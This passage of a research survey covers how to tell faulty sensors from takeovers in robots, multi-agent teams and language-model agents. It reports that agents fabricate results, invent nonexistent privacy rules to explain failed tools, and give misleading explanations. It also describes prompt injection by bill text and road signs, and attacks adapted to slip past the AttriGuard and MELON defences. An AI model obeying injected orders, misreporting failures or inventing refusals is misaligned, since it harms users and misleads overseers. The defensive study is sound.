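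For example, suppose the less accurate test detects 70% of attacks with 20% false alarms, and the more accurate one detects 95% with 5% false alarms. At a 50% probability of attack, the chance of a wrong decision is 25% after the less accurate test and 5% after the more accurate one, a gain of 20 percentage points. At 10%, the error rates are 10% and 5%, so the gain is only 5 points. At 2%, neither test's result would change the decision, so the gain is zero. If the extra burden of the more accurate test is equivalent to 10 points of error, it is worth using at 50% but not at 10%. The paper proves that the attack probabilities at which its immediate gain outweighs this burden form a single range, if there are any. An agent that also considers future steps should use the test throughout that range and perhaps beyond it.

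Tuning against a simulated attacker gave a range of 0.5 to 0.59. Tuning on data without attacks gave a range so narrow that the method never probed, so this version served as a passive comparison. Each attack scenario had 50 runs of ten seconds, and a run failed if the pole fell. Both versions failed much less often than the five alternatives, which included reducing the weight of suspicious measurements and ignoring all sensors after an alert. In the longer attacks, every alternative failed in all 50 runs. Those that replaced suspect measurements with predictions drifted from the true state, while LASE-AD kept using the sensors it still classed as trustworthy.

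The active version did better than the passive one, most clearly when the attacker corrupted several sensors. In one scenario, the attack on the encoder ended at six seconds, while an attack on the motion sensor continued until seven. The passive version kept flagging the encoder during that last second because the two sensors share part of the estimate. With probing, the active version stopped flagging it sooner.

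These are simulations of one small system, and the attacks are constant false offsets. The method identifies which sensor to stop using, but not whether that sensor is faulty or attacked, because a badly calibrated encoder could have the same offset as an attacked one. The model also assumes that no attacker can alter the control input. An intruder who controls the motors could prevent the probe from running as planned.

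### Feeding the policy a known reading

The observer can test for a takeover by bypassing the sensor and giving the policy a reading directly. The delivery robot's intact policy waits after 98% of "blocked" readings. Suppose the alternative is a takeover that makes the robot wait only half the time. The observer feeds "blocked" to the policy ten times, with the wheels off the ground, and counts the waits. The probability of at least nine is

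intact policy: 0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.98⁹ × 0.02 = 0.984

takeover: (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.011

Nine or more waits are about 92 times as likely with the intact policy as under the takeover, while eight or fewer are about 61 times as likely under the takeover. If a takeover was initially a tenth as probable as a sensor problem, seeing eight or fewer waits raises its probability to 86%.

Showing the robot's sensor a blocked crossing ten times can't separate this takeover from a sensor that gives random readings. A random sensor returns "clear" half the time, so the intact policy waits at a rate of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.50. The takeover also produces a rate of 0.50, so the likelihood ratio for any number of waits is 1, however often the observer repeats the test. Feeding the reading directly to the policy bypasses the sensor, so only a change after that point can affect the result.

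The observer can isolate the sensor in a similar way by showing it a blocked crossing and recording its reading instead of the robot's action. The table gives the probability of at least nine expected results in ten trials:

| Test | Healthy robot | Random sensor | Takeover that waits half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed "blocked" to the policy and count waits | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.011 |
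| Show the sensor a blocked crossing and count waits | 0.855 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Show the sensor a blocked crossing and count "blocked" readings | 0.914 | 0.011 | 0.914 |

Where the observer records the response matters as much as where the reading goes in. If an intruder overwrites commands on their way to the wheels, the policy's output will look normal, so the observer has to watch the wheels. But a jammed wheel would also fail this test. By recording both the policy's output and the wheels' movement, the observer can tell a changed policy from a problem further along.

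The observer should also feed in "clear" readings, since a takeover that makes the robot wait everywhere would pass a test that used only "blocked" readings. If the policy has a memory, the observer needs to reset it between trials. The observer can test a language-model agent in the same way, by re-running it with altered inputs.

Ten trials are enough to detect only a large change. If an intruder overrides a tenth of the waits, the robot still waits after 88% of "blocked" readings, and it waits in at least nine of ten trials with probability 0.67. Wald's sequential test would need about 39 trials on average to detect that takeover with a 1% chance each of a false alarm and a miss. No number of trials would reveal an intruder who lets the robot behave normally during tests.

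## Comparing an agent with its peers

Other agents have their own view of the same road, so their readings can partly replace a camera above the crossing. If they run the same policy, they also show the observer how a healthy robot acts on a given reading.

Suppose half of all crossings are blocked, and a second delivery robot at the same crossing reads "blocked". Its sensor is right 95% of the time, so the crossing is blocked with probability 0.95. A healthy first robot would then go with probability 0.95 × 0.058 + 0.05 × 0.922 = 0.101. A first robot with a worn sensor that goes at 49% of blocked crossings would go with probability 0.512. Each such crossing gives the observer an average of 0.53 nats of evidence, compared with 0.73 if a camera that is always right showed the crossing was blocked. A majority vote among three such robots would be wrong about whether the crossing is blocked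 only 0.7% of the time.

These figures depend on the assumption that the robots' sensors err independently and that every robot reports honestly. But the peers may also be faulty, and an intruder may control some of them.

### How many bad agents a network can expose

Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, work out when the sound members of a group can identify the bad ones. The agents have to agree on a number, such as a common speed, by repeatedly averaging their values with those of their neighbours:

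x_i(t+1) = Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + u_i(t)

Here x_i is agent i's value, and the weights a_ij add up to 1 and are zero for agents whose values i doesn't receive. The term u_i is zero for an agent that follows the rule. One agent that ignores its neighbours and repeats the value c will eventually bring the whole group to c. Each sound agent has to use only its neighbours' values to work out which agents have a non-zero u.

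The analysis covers two extremes: faulty agents that know nothing about the network's state or each other's faults, and malicious agents that know the network's structure and state and may collude.

The answer depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. This equals the number of separate paths, sharing no agent along the way, that are sure to exist between any two agents not directly linked. A ring of robots has connectivity 2. For almost any choice of weights, the connectivity needed is:

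| Task for every sound agent | k bad agents | 2 bad agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify faulty agents | k + 1 | 3 |
| Detect that malicious agents are present | k + 1 | 3 |
| Identify malicious agents | 2k + 1 | 5 |

A simplified example shows where these numbers come from. Suppose an observer hears about a distant part of the network through separate chains of relays and allows for up to two bad agents. If an error arrives through two chains, it could come from one faulty agent further back or from a faulty relay in each chain. If a third chain carries the error too, faulty relays can't explain it, because there would have to be three of them.

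Colluding relays can agree on a false account that fits the averaging rule as well as the truth does. With three chains and two liars, the observer notices the disagreement but can't tell whether the two relays that agree are lying or the third one is. With four chains, it may get two accounts, each from two relays. With five, the three honest relays outnumber the two liars. In general, the observer has to rule out every other group of k agents that could have produced the same data. The two groups together can have 2k members, so it needs 2k + 1 chains to ensure that at least one avoids both. For independent faults, k + 1 chains are enough, because such faults almost never produce a consistent false account.

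Pasqualetti and colleagues work through two examples on a network of eight agents with connectivity 3. In the first, agents 3 and 7 send random signals. Agent 1 considers all 35 possible sets of three other agents and, for each set, computes residuals that each respond to only one member. The residual for agent 4 settles at zero, while those for agents 3 and 7 do not, so agent 1 identifies the right pair. In the second example, the bad agents collude. From certain starting values, agents 2 and 4 can send signals that give agent 1 exactly the data that agents 6 and 8 could have produced, so agent 1 can't tell which pair is bad.

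Pasqualetti and colleagues call a group of agents malicious if its signal can't be identified, and faulty otherwise, so an attacker who sends random noise counts as faulty. The bounds describe when an observer can find the bad agents, but don't explain why those agents went bad. However, signals that can't be identified almost never arise by chance. An observer who finds that two separate pairs of agents explain the data equally well therefore has some reason to suspect collusion, even without knowing which pair is guilty.

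The method requires every agent to know the whole network and an upper limit on the number of bad agents, and its equations don't include measurement noise. With 30 agents and up to two bad ones, each agent would have to examine 3,654 sets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects to classical fault-tolerance guarantees partly because they assume a fixed, known number of bad agents, whereas a compromise can spread from one agent to the next.

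The analysis also assumes that an agent sends the same value to all its neighbours. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) reserves the word "Byzantine" for agents that may send different values to different neighbours. Danny Dolev showed in 1982 that this harder problem can be solved only if the bad agents number fewer than half the network's connectivity and fewer than a third of all agents. Tolerating two bad agents therefore requires a connectivity of at least five and a total of at least seven agents.

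A less demanding method divides the network into weakly linked clusters and has each agent check only its own cluster. In an example with seven agents, agent 2 misbehaves inside agent 1's cluster and agent 7 misbehaves outside it. When the links between clusters have a weight of 0.01, agent 2's residual is above 0.1, while the residual of agent 3, which is sound, stays below 0.05. At a weight of 0.03, disturbances from outside the cluster can lead to residuals of 0.01 for agent 2 and 0.12 for agent 3, so agent 1 wrongly identifies its neighbour agent 3 as the one misbehaving.

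### Peers that judge each other's answers

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to language models that answer a question together. They define faulty agents as those that follow the protocol but make mistakes, and adversarial agents as those that ignore it. They assume that a neighbour can't tell the two apart.

In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of the lowest that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They use a property called r-robustness instead of connectivity. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If r is F + 1, information can still spread through the network when each agent discards F neighbours' answers. This condition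 can require fewer links than one based on connectivity.

In a test with seven agents and 30 commonsense questions, one adversary always claimed full confidence. When every agent could hear every other, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under an older method that relied on self-reported confidence. It stayed at 69.5% under the new method, in which the receiver does the scoring.

The weaker models, which Lee and colleagues class as faulty, sometimes improved through the exchange. On mathematics problems in a randomly linked network, their accuracy rose from 25% to 38%, while the stronger models' accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. An agent that corrects itself after hearing from its peers behaves more like a faulty agent than a hostile one. This evidence is weak, because an adversary can pretend to accept a correction and some faults persist whatever the peers report.

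### Teams that have learned to cooperate

The averaging rule gives every agent a known formula to follow. A team trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula, so each agent has to learn what to expect from its peers.

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presented an early method of this kind. Each agent trains a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward through time, to predict a peer's action from the agent's own observations. As in one of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's scores, the agent divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action, but here the probabilities are based on what a teammate can see. The agent raises an alarm when the average logarithm of this ratio falls too low.

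The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Game | Attacker replaces the actions | Attacker alters the observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft II, 5 agents | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, 10 agents | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Predators chasing prey, 3 agents | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Collecting food, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

The first column shows a takeover and the second a sensor attack. The detector raises the same alarm for both because teammates see only the victim's actions. Kazari and colleagues consider this a strength, which it is for detection. They also trained an attacker to evade the alarm. In most games the attacker had to do less damage to stay hidden, but in the food game it did as much harm as an unrestrained attacker, and the alarm caught it only about a fifth of the time. They suggest that the agents' views in that game may have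 had too little in common, or that the task may require such precise coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) compares more kinds of disturbance. Its agents are simulated traffic signals, each controlling one junction and exchanging information with its neighbours. Murimi disturbs the readings of some agents by inverting the reported queues or adding random noise, and overrides the actions of some by fixing a signal on one phase or making several signals favour the same phase.

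The method collects two kinds of evidence about each signal:

1. It sorts all the signals' observations into eight typical traffic states and records how each signal moves from one combination of state and action to the next. A signal stuck on one phase has an unusually simple record.
2. It measures how far the signal's learned pattern of communication departs from a baseline in which most links are inactive.

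An algorithm called Isolation Forest then splits the data at random and gives a high suspicion score to any signal that a few splits can separate from the rest. One version averages the Isolation Forest score for behaviour with the communication measure, and another runs the algorithm on both kinds of evidence together. The results below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over tests in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the signals were bad. The last column gives results for a simple test for unusual observations.

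| Disturbance | Averaged score, 25 signals | Joint score, 25 signals | Averaged score, 100 signals | Joint score, 100 signals | Observations only, 100 signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted queues | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Noisy readings | 0.530 | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Fixed action | 0.364 | 0.592 | 0.742 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordinated actions | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

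On the larger grid, the joint score is good at finding signals whose actions someone has overridden, but little better than guessing at finding noisy readings, the disturbance most like an ordinary failing sensor. Murimi acknowledges that no version is best throughout.

When 10% of the 100 signals were bad, the joint score reached 0.982 for both fixed and coordinated actions. The averages in the table imply that it fell to about 0.87 and 0.84 at the higher shares. One likely reason is that a method that looks for unusual agents works less well when bad ones are common. At the 10% level, on average between seven and eight of the ten signals it flagged were bad. It flagged ten because Murimi gave it the true number of bad signals, which nobody would know in practice.

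The suspicion score can flag an agent but can't identify the cause. A signal fixed on one phase might have a hacked controller or a jammed relay, and inverted queue readings might come from an intruder or a wiring mistake. The test that used only observations doesn't separate sensor problems from takeovers either. On the larger grid, it did better on the two kinds of takeover than on inverted or noisy readings, perhaps because queues soon become unusual at a signal that ignores traffic.

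Such knock-on effects can also lead the observer to the wrong agent, because the first agent to behave abnormally may be reacting to a smaller problem in a teammate. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address this in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Their method first flags the agent whose policy becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations. It then uses the team's learned estimates of how each agent's actions affect the others to find whose deviations the flagged agent amplified. The method identified the true source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases in two simulated environments. Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure starts with a single agent, so they did not test attacks on several agents at once.

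A standard learned from peers can also drift. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) monitors language-model agents by comparing their internal activations with a typical pattern, which it can update using agents that passed earlier checks. Any compromised agent that passed would then influence the pattern. Gradual updates reduce this effect, but a patient intruder could still shift the pattern over time.

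### Monitors that may themselves be wrong

Robots that watch each other can pool what they see, which helps when one of them has a blocked view. *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots* (Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues) considers what happens when some of the shared reports are false. In its example, automated cars on a motorway must return to the right-hand lane when it is free. Car 3 stays in the left lane and broadcasts that there is a sixth car ahead, which would justify its behaviour if the car existed.

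Car 2, which is following, trusts its own sensors for what it can see. It accepts a report about anything else only if the report passes two checks:

1. The reported position must be physically possible. A known car can't have moved further than its speed allows, and a new one has to appear near the edge of communication range.
2. At least m + 1 cars must give compatible reports, where m is the number of liars the system should tolerate.

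With m = 1, car 2 accepts a real fifth car after two cars, including the fifth car itself, have reported it. Only car 3 reports the sixth, so car 2 leaves it out. The method assumes that most agents around any given agent are not malicious and that enough sound agents can see each car. A larger m therefore needs denser traffic, and an honest report from a single witness doesn't count.

Rejecting the report doesn't reveal why car 3 sent it. If a radar fault produced a ghost image, car 3's policy would keep it in the left lane and it would sincerely report a car ahead. A car sending a deliberately false report would move and report in the same way. Bicchi and colleagues allow for both spontaneous and malicious failures of monitors and handle them alike. To tell a fault from a lie, the observer would need data from closer to the sensor, such as the stored radar signal.

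Comparing a peer's messages with its actions reveals more about takeovers. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) have each agent estimate what it would have sent in a teammate's place, then reduce its trust if the teammate's actions don't match its messages. If delivery robots broadcast their readings, the messages can serve as a log, and a robot that repeatedly announces "blocked" and then drives on has probably been taken over. However, an intruder who controls both the messages and the commands can make them match, and Piazza and Behzadan found that their defence tends to distrust sound teammates.

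A peer that misbehaves only occasionally is harder to catch. Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, found that a constant trust threshold fails in this case. They use a threshold that changes over time and prove that, under their conditions, sound agents eventually classify their neighbours correctly. They classify neighbours only as trusted or untrusted, which doesn't distinguish an intermittent fault from an occasional lie.

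### When the majority is wrong

A majority is reliable only if its members don't share a problem. With three robots whose sensors are independent, the majority is wrong at 0.7% of blocked crossings. Suppose that at 2% of blocked crossings a low sun makes every camera read "clear". The majority is then wrong at 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 = 2.7% of blocked crossings, nearly four times as often. Adding more robots of the same type can't bring the rate below 2%.

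A shared defect can also make the only sound agent look faulty. Suppose half of all crossings are blocked, and five robots meet the same crossing. Four go and the fifth waits. If their errors are independent, this pattern is about 4,700 times as likely at a clear crossing as at a blocked one, so the observer will conclude that the fifth robot misread the road. But suppose the other four have had a software update that the fifth hasn't, and there is a 1% chance that the update left their readings stuck at "clear". The ratio falls to about 6, which leaves a 14% probability that the crossing is blocked and the fifth robot is right.

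The observer can then check whether the four ever wait. Averaged over clear and blocked crossings, a healthy robot waits half the time, so the probability that it never waits in ten crossings is about 1 in 1,000. For a robot whose reading is stuck at "clear", the probability is 82%. This check exposes the shared defect but can't show what caused it, since an intruder who tampered with the update could produce the same behaviour as a programming error.

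Language-model agents can share errors too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists monoculture collapse and conformity bias among the threats to groups of agents. In a monoculture, many agents depend on the same model and so share its weaknesses. Conformity makes the problem worse because agents that adjust their answers to match the group no longer provide independent evidence.

A shared fault can closely resemble coordination. In 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, during a check flight. According to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010), technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* records that the two sensors stuck within about two minutes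 of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were normal for cruising flight, so neither reading looked wrong at the time.

A vote among the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors would have favoured the two frozen ones as soon as the true angle changed. Anyone who took matching errors as a sign of collusion would have suspected sabotage, but a badly done rinse had caused both errors. The useful warning came from a different kind of measurement. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* describes how the aircraft's weight calculated from the angle of attack disagreed with the weight based on take-off weight and fuel consumption. The system displayed a message asking the crew to check the weight, but they didn't notice it.

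## Language-model agents: wrong tool results and injected instructions

The delivery robot gets its readings from a camera, while a language-model agent gets them as text from tools such as an inbox or a database. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay this month's electricity bill. It calls one tool to fetch the bill, then another to send the money.

A tool can fail in the same way as a sensor. If a bug moves the decimal point and the tool returns £940 for a bill of £94, the agent follows its usual policy and pays too much. This is a sensor fault, as is an empty result from a database that holds the record. If an outsider alters the amount the tool returns, that is a sensor attack, and the agent again overpays because it applies its usual policy to a wrong amount.

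Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose someone has added a line to the bill telling the agent to send £940 to another account, and the agent does so. The tool returned the document exactly as it stands, and the model still responds to any given text as it always did, but an outsider has chosen the payment.

In the control engineers' equation u = π(x̂, r), the policy π chooses the action u from x̂, the agent's estimate of the state of the world, and r, its instruction. Tool results should affect only x̂, but the injected line replaces r. The policy is intact if "policy" means the model's response to any text, but the outsider has replaced it if "policy" means the agent's response to facts when carrying out the user's instruction. An observer who wants to know who chose the payment needs the second, narrower meaning.

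Some of the earlier tests are much weaker for an agent that obeys text in its readings. A particular reading could lead such an agent to take almost any action, so its behaviour alone rarely rules out a sensor fault. A log of the readings still helps, but the observer also has to work out whether the agent used a tool result as information or followed it as an instruction.

### Replaying a step without the orders

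One way to find out is to take the orders out of the tool results, keep the facts, and see whether the agent still does the same thing. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a program that does this before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A language model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns code-like structures into prose and turns orders into third-person descriptions. "Send £940 to this account" might become "The text mentions a payment of £940 to an account".
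3. AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same user task and the same record of past actions, but with the rewritten results in place of the originals.
4. It checks whether the proposed call reappears. A call with the same tool and the same arguments passes, and one whose tool doesn't appear in the replay fails. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's task.
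5. A call that passes goes ahead. One that fails returns an empty result, with a warning to the agent to keep to the user's task.

Keeping the past actions fixed prevents a misleading comparison. If the replay started from the beginning, the agent might act in a different order, and harmless differences could build up until the calls no longer matched.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the tool results on a call c:

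control effect = log P(c | original results) − log P(c | results without orders)

The control effect is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the agent makes a payment with probability 0.90 after the original results and 0.01 after the rewritten ones, the control effect is ln 90, or 4.5 nats. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, it is 0.05 nats. Outsiders can't get these probabilities from commercial models, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in a single replay.

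The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The table gives results for two of the four models. The attack figures are averages over four standard types of injection, and the last two rows come from runs with just one of those types.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | With AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B alone | With AttriGuard |
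| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| Time per task | 11.5 s | 32.4 s | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |
| Input tokens (units of text) | 11,924 | 12,804 | 22,770 | 45,419 |

The replay doubles the input for Llama but adds little for Gemini, because the unprotected Gemini agent used many extra tokens carrying out the attackers' orders. The token counts exclude those used by the model that does the rewriting and judging.

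He and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so the best guide is how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. With Llama, that number fell from 55 to 50 of the 92 tasks. The largest drop was Llama's on the travel tasks, at roughly 20%. They attribute this to false alarms on long tasks, some of which need up to 18 calls. If each legitimate call had a 1% chance of failing the test, an 18-call task would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm.

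The strength of the rewriting also matters. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker version that changed only code-like structures let 12% of attacks through. When the agent always worked from the rewritten results, no attacks succeeded, but it completed only 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under the standard method. AttriGuard therefore uses the rewritten text only for the check.

Results were less clear-cut on a second set of tasks, Agent Security Bench, where average attack success on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 88% to 40%. He et al. attribute the remaining successes mainly to tasks in which the user's own instruction asks for the forbidden action, which AttriGuard allows by design.

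They also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and could try 200 versions of an injection in each of 61 cases. The attacks succeeded in four cases against Gemini and six against Llama. In all of them, the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. The successful text only mentioned that the site had more information, without telling the agent to visit it, and visiting it was a plausible step in the user's task. By removing the instruction, the attacker turned the injection into misleading information, which is closer to a sensor attack.

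### Replaying a step without the user's task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite change. It keeps the tool results and replaces the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the agent still proposes the same call, the instruction to make it probably came from the tool results.

The masked run may reach an injected instruction sooner than the original run, because it has no user task to finish first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It compares the calls by meaning, so small differences in wording don't prevent a match.

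| | AttriGuard | MELON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept for the replay | User's task and past actions | Tool results |
| Changed for the replay | Tool results lose their orders | A neutral task replaces the user's task, and past actions are left out |
| Sign of injection | The proposed call disappears | The proposed call appears |
| Response | Blocks the call and lets the agent continue | Stops the whole run |

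On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 80% to 68%, and roughly doubled the number of model calls.

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 ordinary tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks. They may be, but the alarm doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the source. With the user's task hidden, MELON can't distinguish an instruction the user has approved from one an attacker has planted. AttriGuard doesn't handle this case either, and He and colleagues exclude it from their tests.

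Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the agent could achieve the attacker's goal in its written reply, without a tool call, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it couldn't detect these attacks.

In tests by He and colleagues, MELON let through 0.26% of standard attacks on Gemini but 10.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. Zhu and colleagues had measured 1.3% on the same Llama model, so the result depends heavily on the test set-up. Attackers who adapted to MELON succeeded in 50 of the 61 cases on Gemini. The developers of a competing method built that attack and ran the test, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

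### A false number and no order

Neither method checks whether a tool result is true. The electricity bill shows what follows from this. The table gives the results that the two procedures should produce if every rewrite and replay works as intended:

| What the tool returns | AttriGuard | MELON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true bill for £94 | Payment reappears, no alarm | No payment in the masked run, no alarm |
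| A bill for £940 because of a bug | Payment reappears, no alarm | No payment in the masked run, no alarm |
| A bill for £940 because an attacker changed the figure | Payment reappears, no alarm | No payment in the masked run, no alarm |
| The true bill plus an order to send £940 elsewhere | Injected payment disappears, alarm | Injected payment appears, alarm |

AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the false figure, so the agent proposes the same £940 payment in the replay. In MELON's masked run, the agent has a bill to summarise and no order to follow, so it proposes no payment that could match the original. Neither defence raises an alarm, which is correct in that nobody has injected an order, but the user still loses £846.

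Many real bills include a line such as "please pay by Friday". MELON's masked run might follow that line and propose the payment, which would raise an alarm even though the bill is genuine.

The tests can still help explain a wrong payment after the event. Suppose AttriGuard flags 90% of payments caused by injected instructions and 2% of payments based on a false figure. An alarm then multiplies the odds of injection over a false figure by 45, and no alarm divides them by about 10. But if there is no alarm, the result doesn't help determine whether a bug or an attacker made the figure false.

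To find where the error arose, the observer needs a second source, such as the electricity company's record or the log of what the tool received. If both show £94, the error arose inside the tool. Feeding the agent the correct figure, as in the substitution test, would also show that its policy still produces the right payment.

### Agents that don't notice a bad reading

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents seldom notice implausible results. Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. A request for the weather in London, for example, might go out as a request for Manchester. This change corrupts a command, but the agent sees only the result for the wrong city.

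Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and none of its calls had a formatting error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Error rates were high even without the change, partly because the test set-up didn't give the agents the exact names of the inputs each tool required.

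The logs contained both the agent's request and the request that the tool received. In 286 pairs, the answer was right without the change and wrong with it. In 157 of these pairs, the agent never repeated the call correctly, and in 152 of those its own request had been right. An observer who compared the two requests could see that the error arose after the agent made its request, but one who saw only the final answer might blame the agent.

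The measured rise in errors also depends on how the observer marks the answers. Gurram checked them against the correct tool results and found a rise of 22 percentage points. When three language models marked the same answers against short descriptions of the tasks, the measured rise was only 2.5 points. The descriptions didn't contain the correct values, so the models often couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

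An empty result can mislead an agent too. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave agents 30 routine requests and 12 simulated business tools, covering areas such as bank balances, contracts and medical records. Every tool failed silently, reporting success but returning an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with almost everything missing. Singh ran each request with each type of failure on four models, for a total of 480 trials, and excluded the 84 that ended in errors such as endless retries.

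Another language model then sorted the replies. In an honest reply, the agent admitted that the tool had failed. In a fabrication, the agent treated the failed result as real data, for instance by reporting a balance of zero. In an invented refusal, the agent blamed a privacy rule or another policy that didn't exist. In a second round, Singh added a line to the agents' standing instructions telling them to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information.

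| Model | Honest | Fabrication | Invented refusal | Invented refusal with the safety line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 3.1% |
| All | 43.2% | 56.6% | 0.25% | 3.95% |

Singh's 56.6% fabrication rate includes misunderstandings as well as inventions. One reply counted as a fabrication says that there seems to be no profile data for a user. The tool had failed and returned a null value, which an agent could reasonably take to mean that no data existed.

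The rise in invented refusals is clearer, from 1 in 396 trials to 15 in 380. A person who labelled the 16 cases without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model on 15. Singh tested four models, all from 2024, so current agents may behave differently.

### A sign in front of the camera

Injected orders can also reach a robot through its camera. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robotic vehicle controlled by a model that interprets both images and text. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. The researchers then placed a printed sign in view that told it to proceed. The table shows how often the model gave the command to proceed:

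| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These rates count the commands the models gave in response to photographs from the robot's camera, taken in varied light and positions, not collisions. In simulated flights, a drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign. When the dangerous roof had a sign calling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

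The figures without a sign show how often each model makes the same mistake unprompted. The more often it does, the weaker the mistake is as evidence of an attack. GPT-4o is about 20 times as likely to give a command to proceed when the other vehicle carries the sign as when there is no sign, while InternVL is only about 3 times as likely. InternVL obeyed the sign less often, but its ordinary errors would make an attack harder to recognise from its behaviour.

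The camera recorded the scene correctly in every case, so a test of the camera would find nothing wrong. A person looking at the stored image would see the obstacle and the sign. Repeating the trial without the sign, as Burbano and colleagues did for comparison, shows how much of the behaviour depends on the sign.

Ignoring every sign is a poor defence, because a vehicle may have to obey a sign held up by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. The to-do list poses the same difficulty, because the user has approved some outside instructions but not whatever an attacker might add.

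### The agent's own explanation as evidence

An observer can ask a language-model agent why it did something, but the answer is another output of the system under investigation. He and colleagues reject such answers as a basis for their test because a compromised agent can produce a convincing justification for a harmful tool call.

The CHAI experiments include one model explanation that would help an observer find the cause and one that would mislead them. In the vehicle test, GPT-4o's output mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as the reason for proceeding. In another driving test, a sign made the model turn left although pedestrians were crossing. The model's explanation was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn, with no mention of the sign. Someone who believed it might have started by checking how the camera system recognises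 traffic lights.

An agent can give a false explanation without any attacker. The invented refusals in Singh's study make a broken tool look like a working privacy rule, so staff have no reason to repair the tool. Suppose a real restriction blocks one request in 100, and the agent always cites it, while a tool silently fails on one request in 20. If the agent invents a policy refusal in 3.95% of those failures, about one in six of its policy refusals is false.

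The share could be much higher for sensitive records. Nine of the 15 invented refusals in the second round concerned medical records. Singh ran at most 32 trials with such records, so at least 28% of them produced an invented refusal. At that rate, more than half of the policy refusals in the example would be false. The trials were few, but they suggest that an observer should be most careful with a privacy explanation where it sounds most natural.

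Singh proposes a simple check that flags replies that cite a policy when the tool returned an empty or malformed result. In the first round it raised no false alarms, but it missed the only invented refusal, which used none of the words the check looks for.

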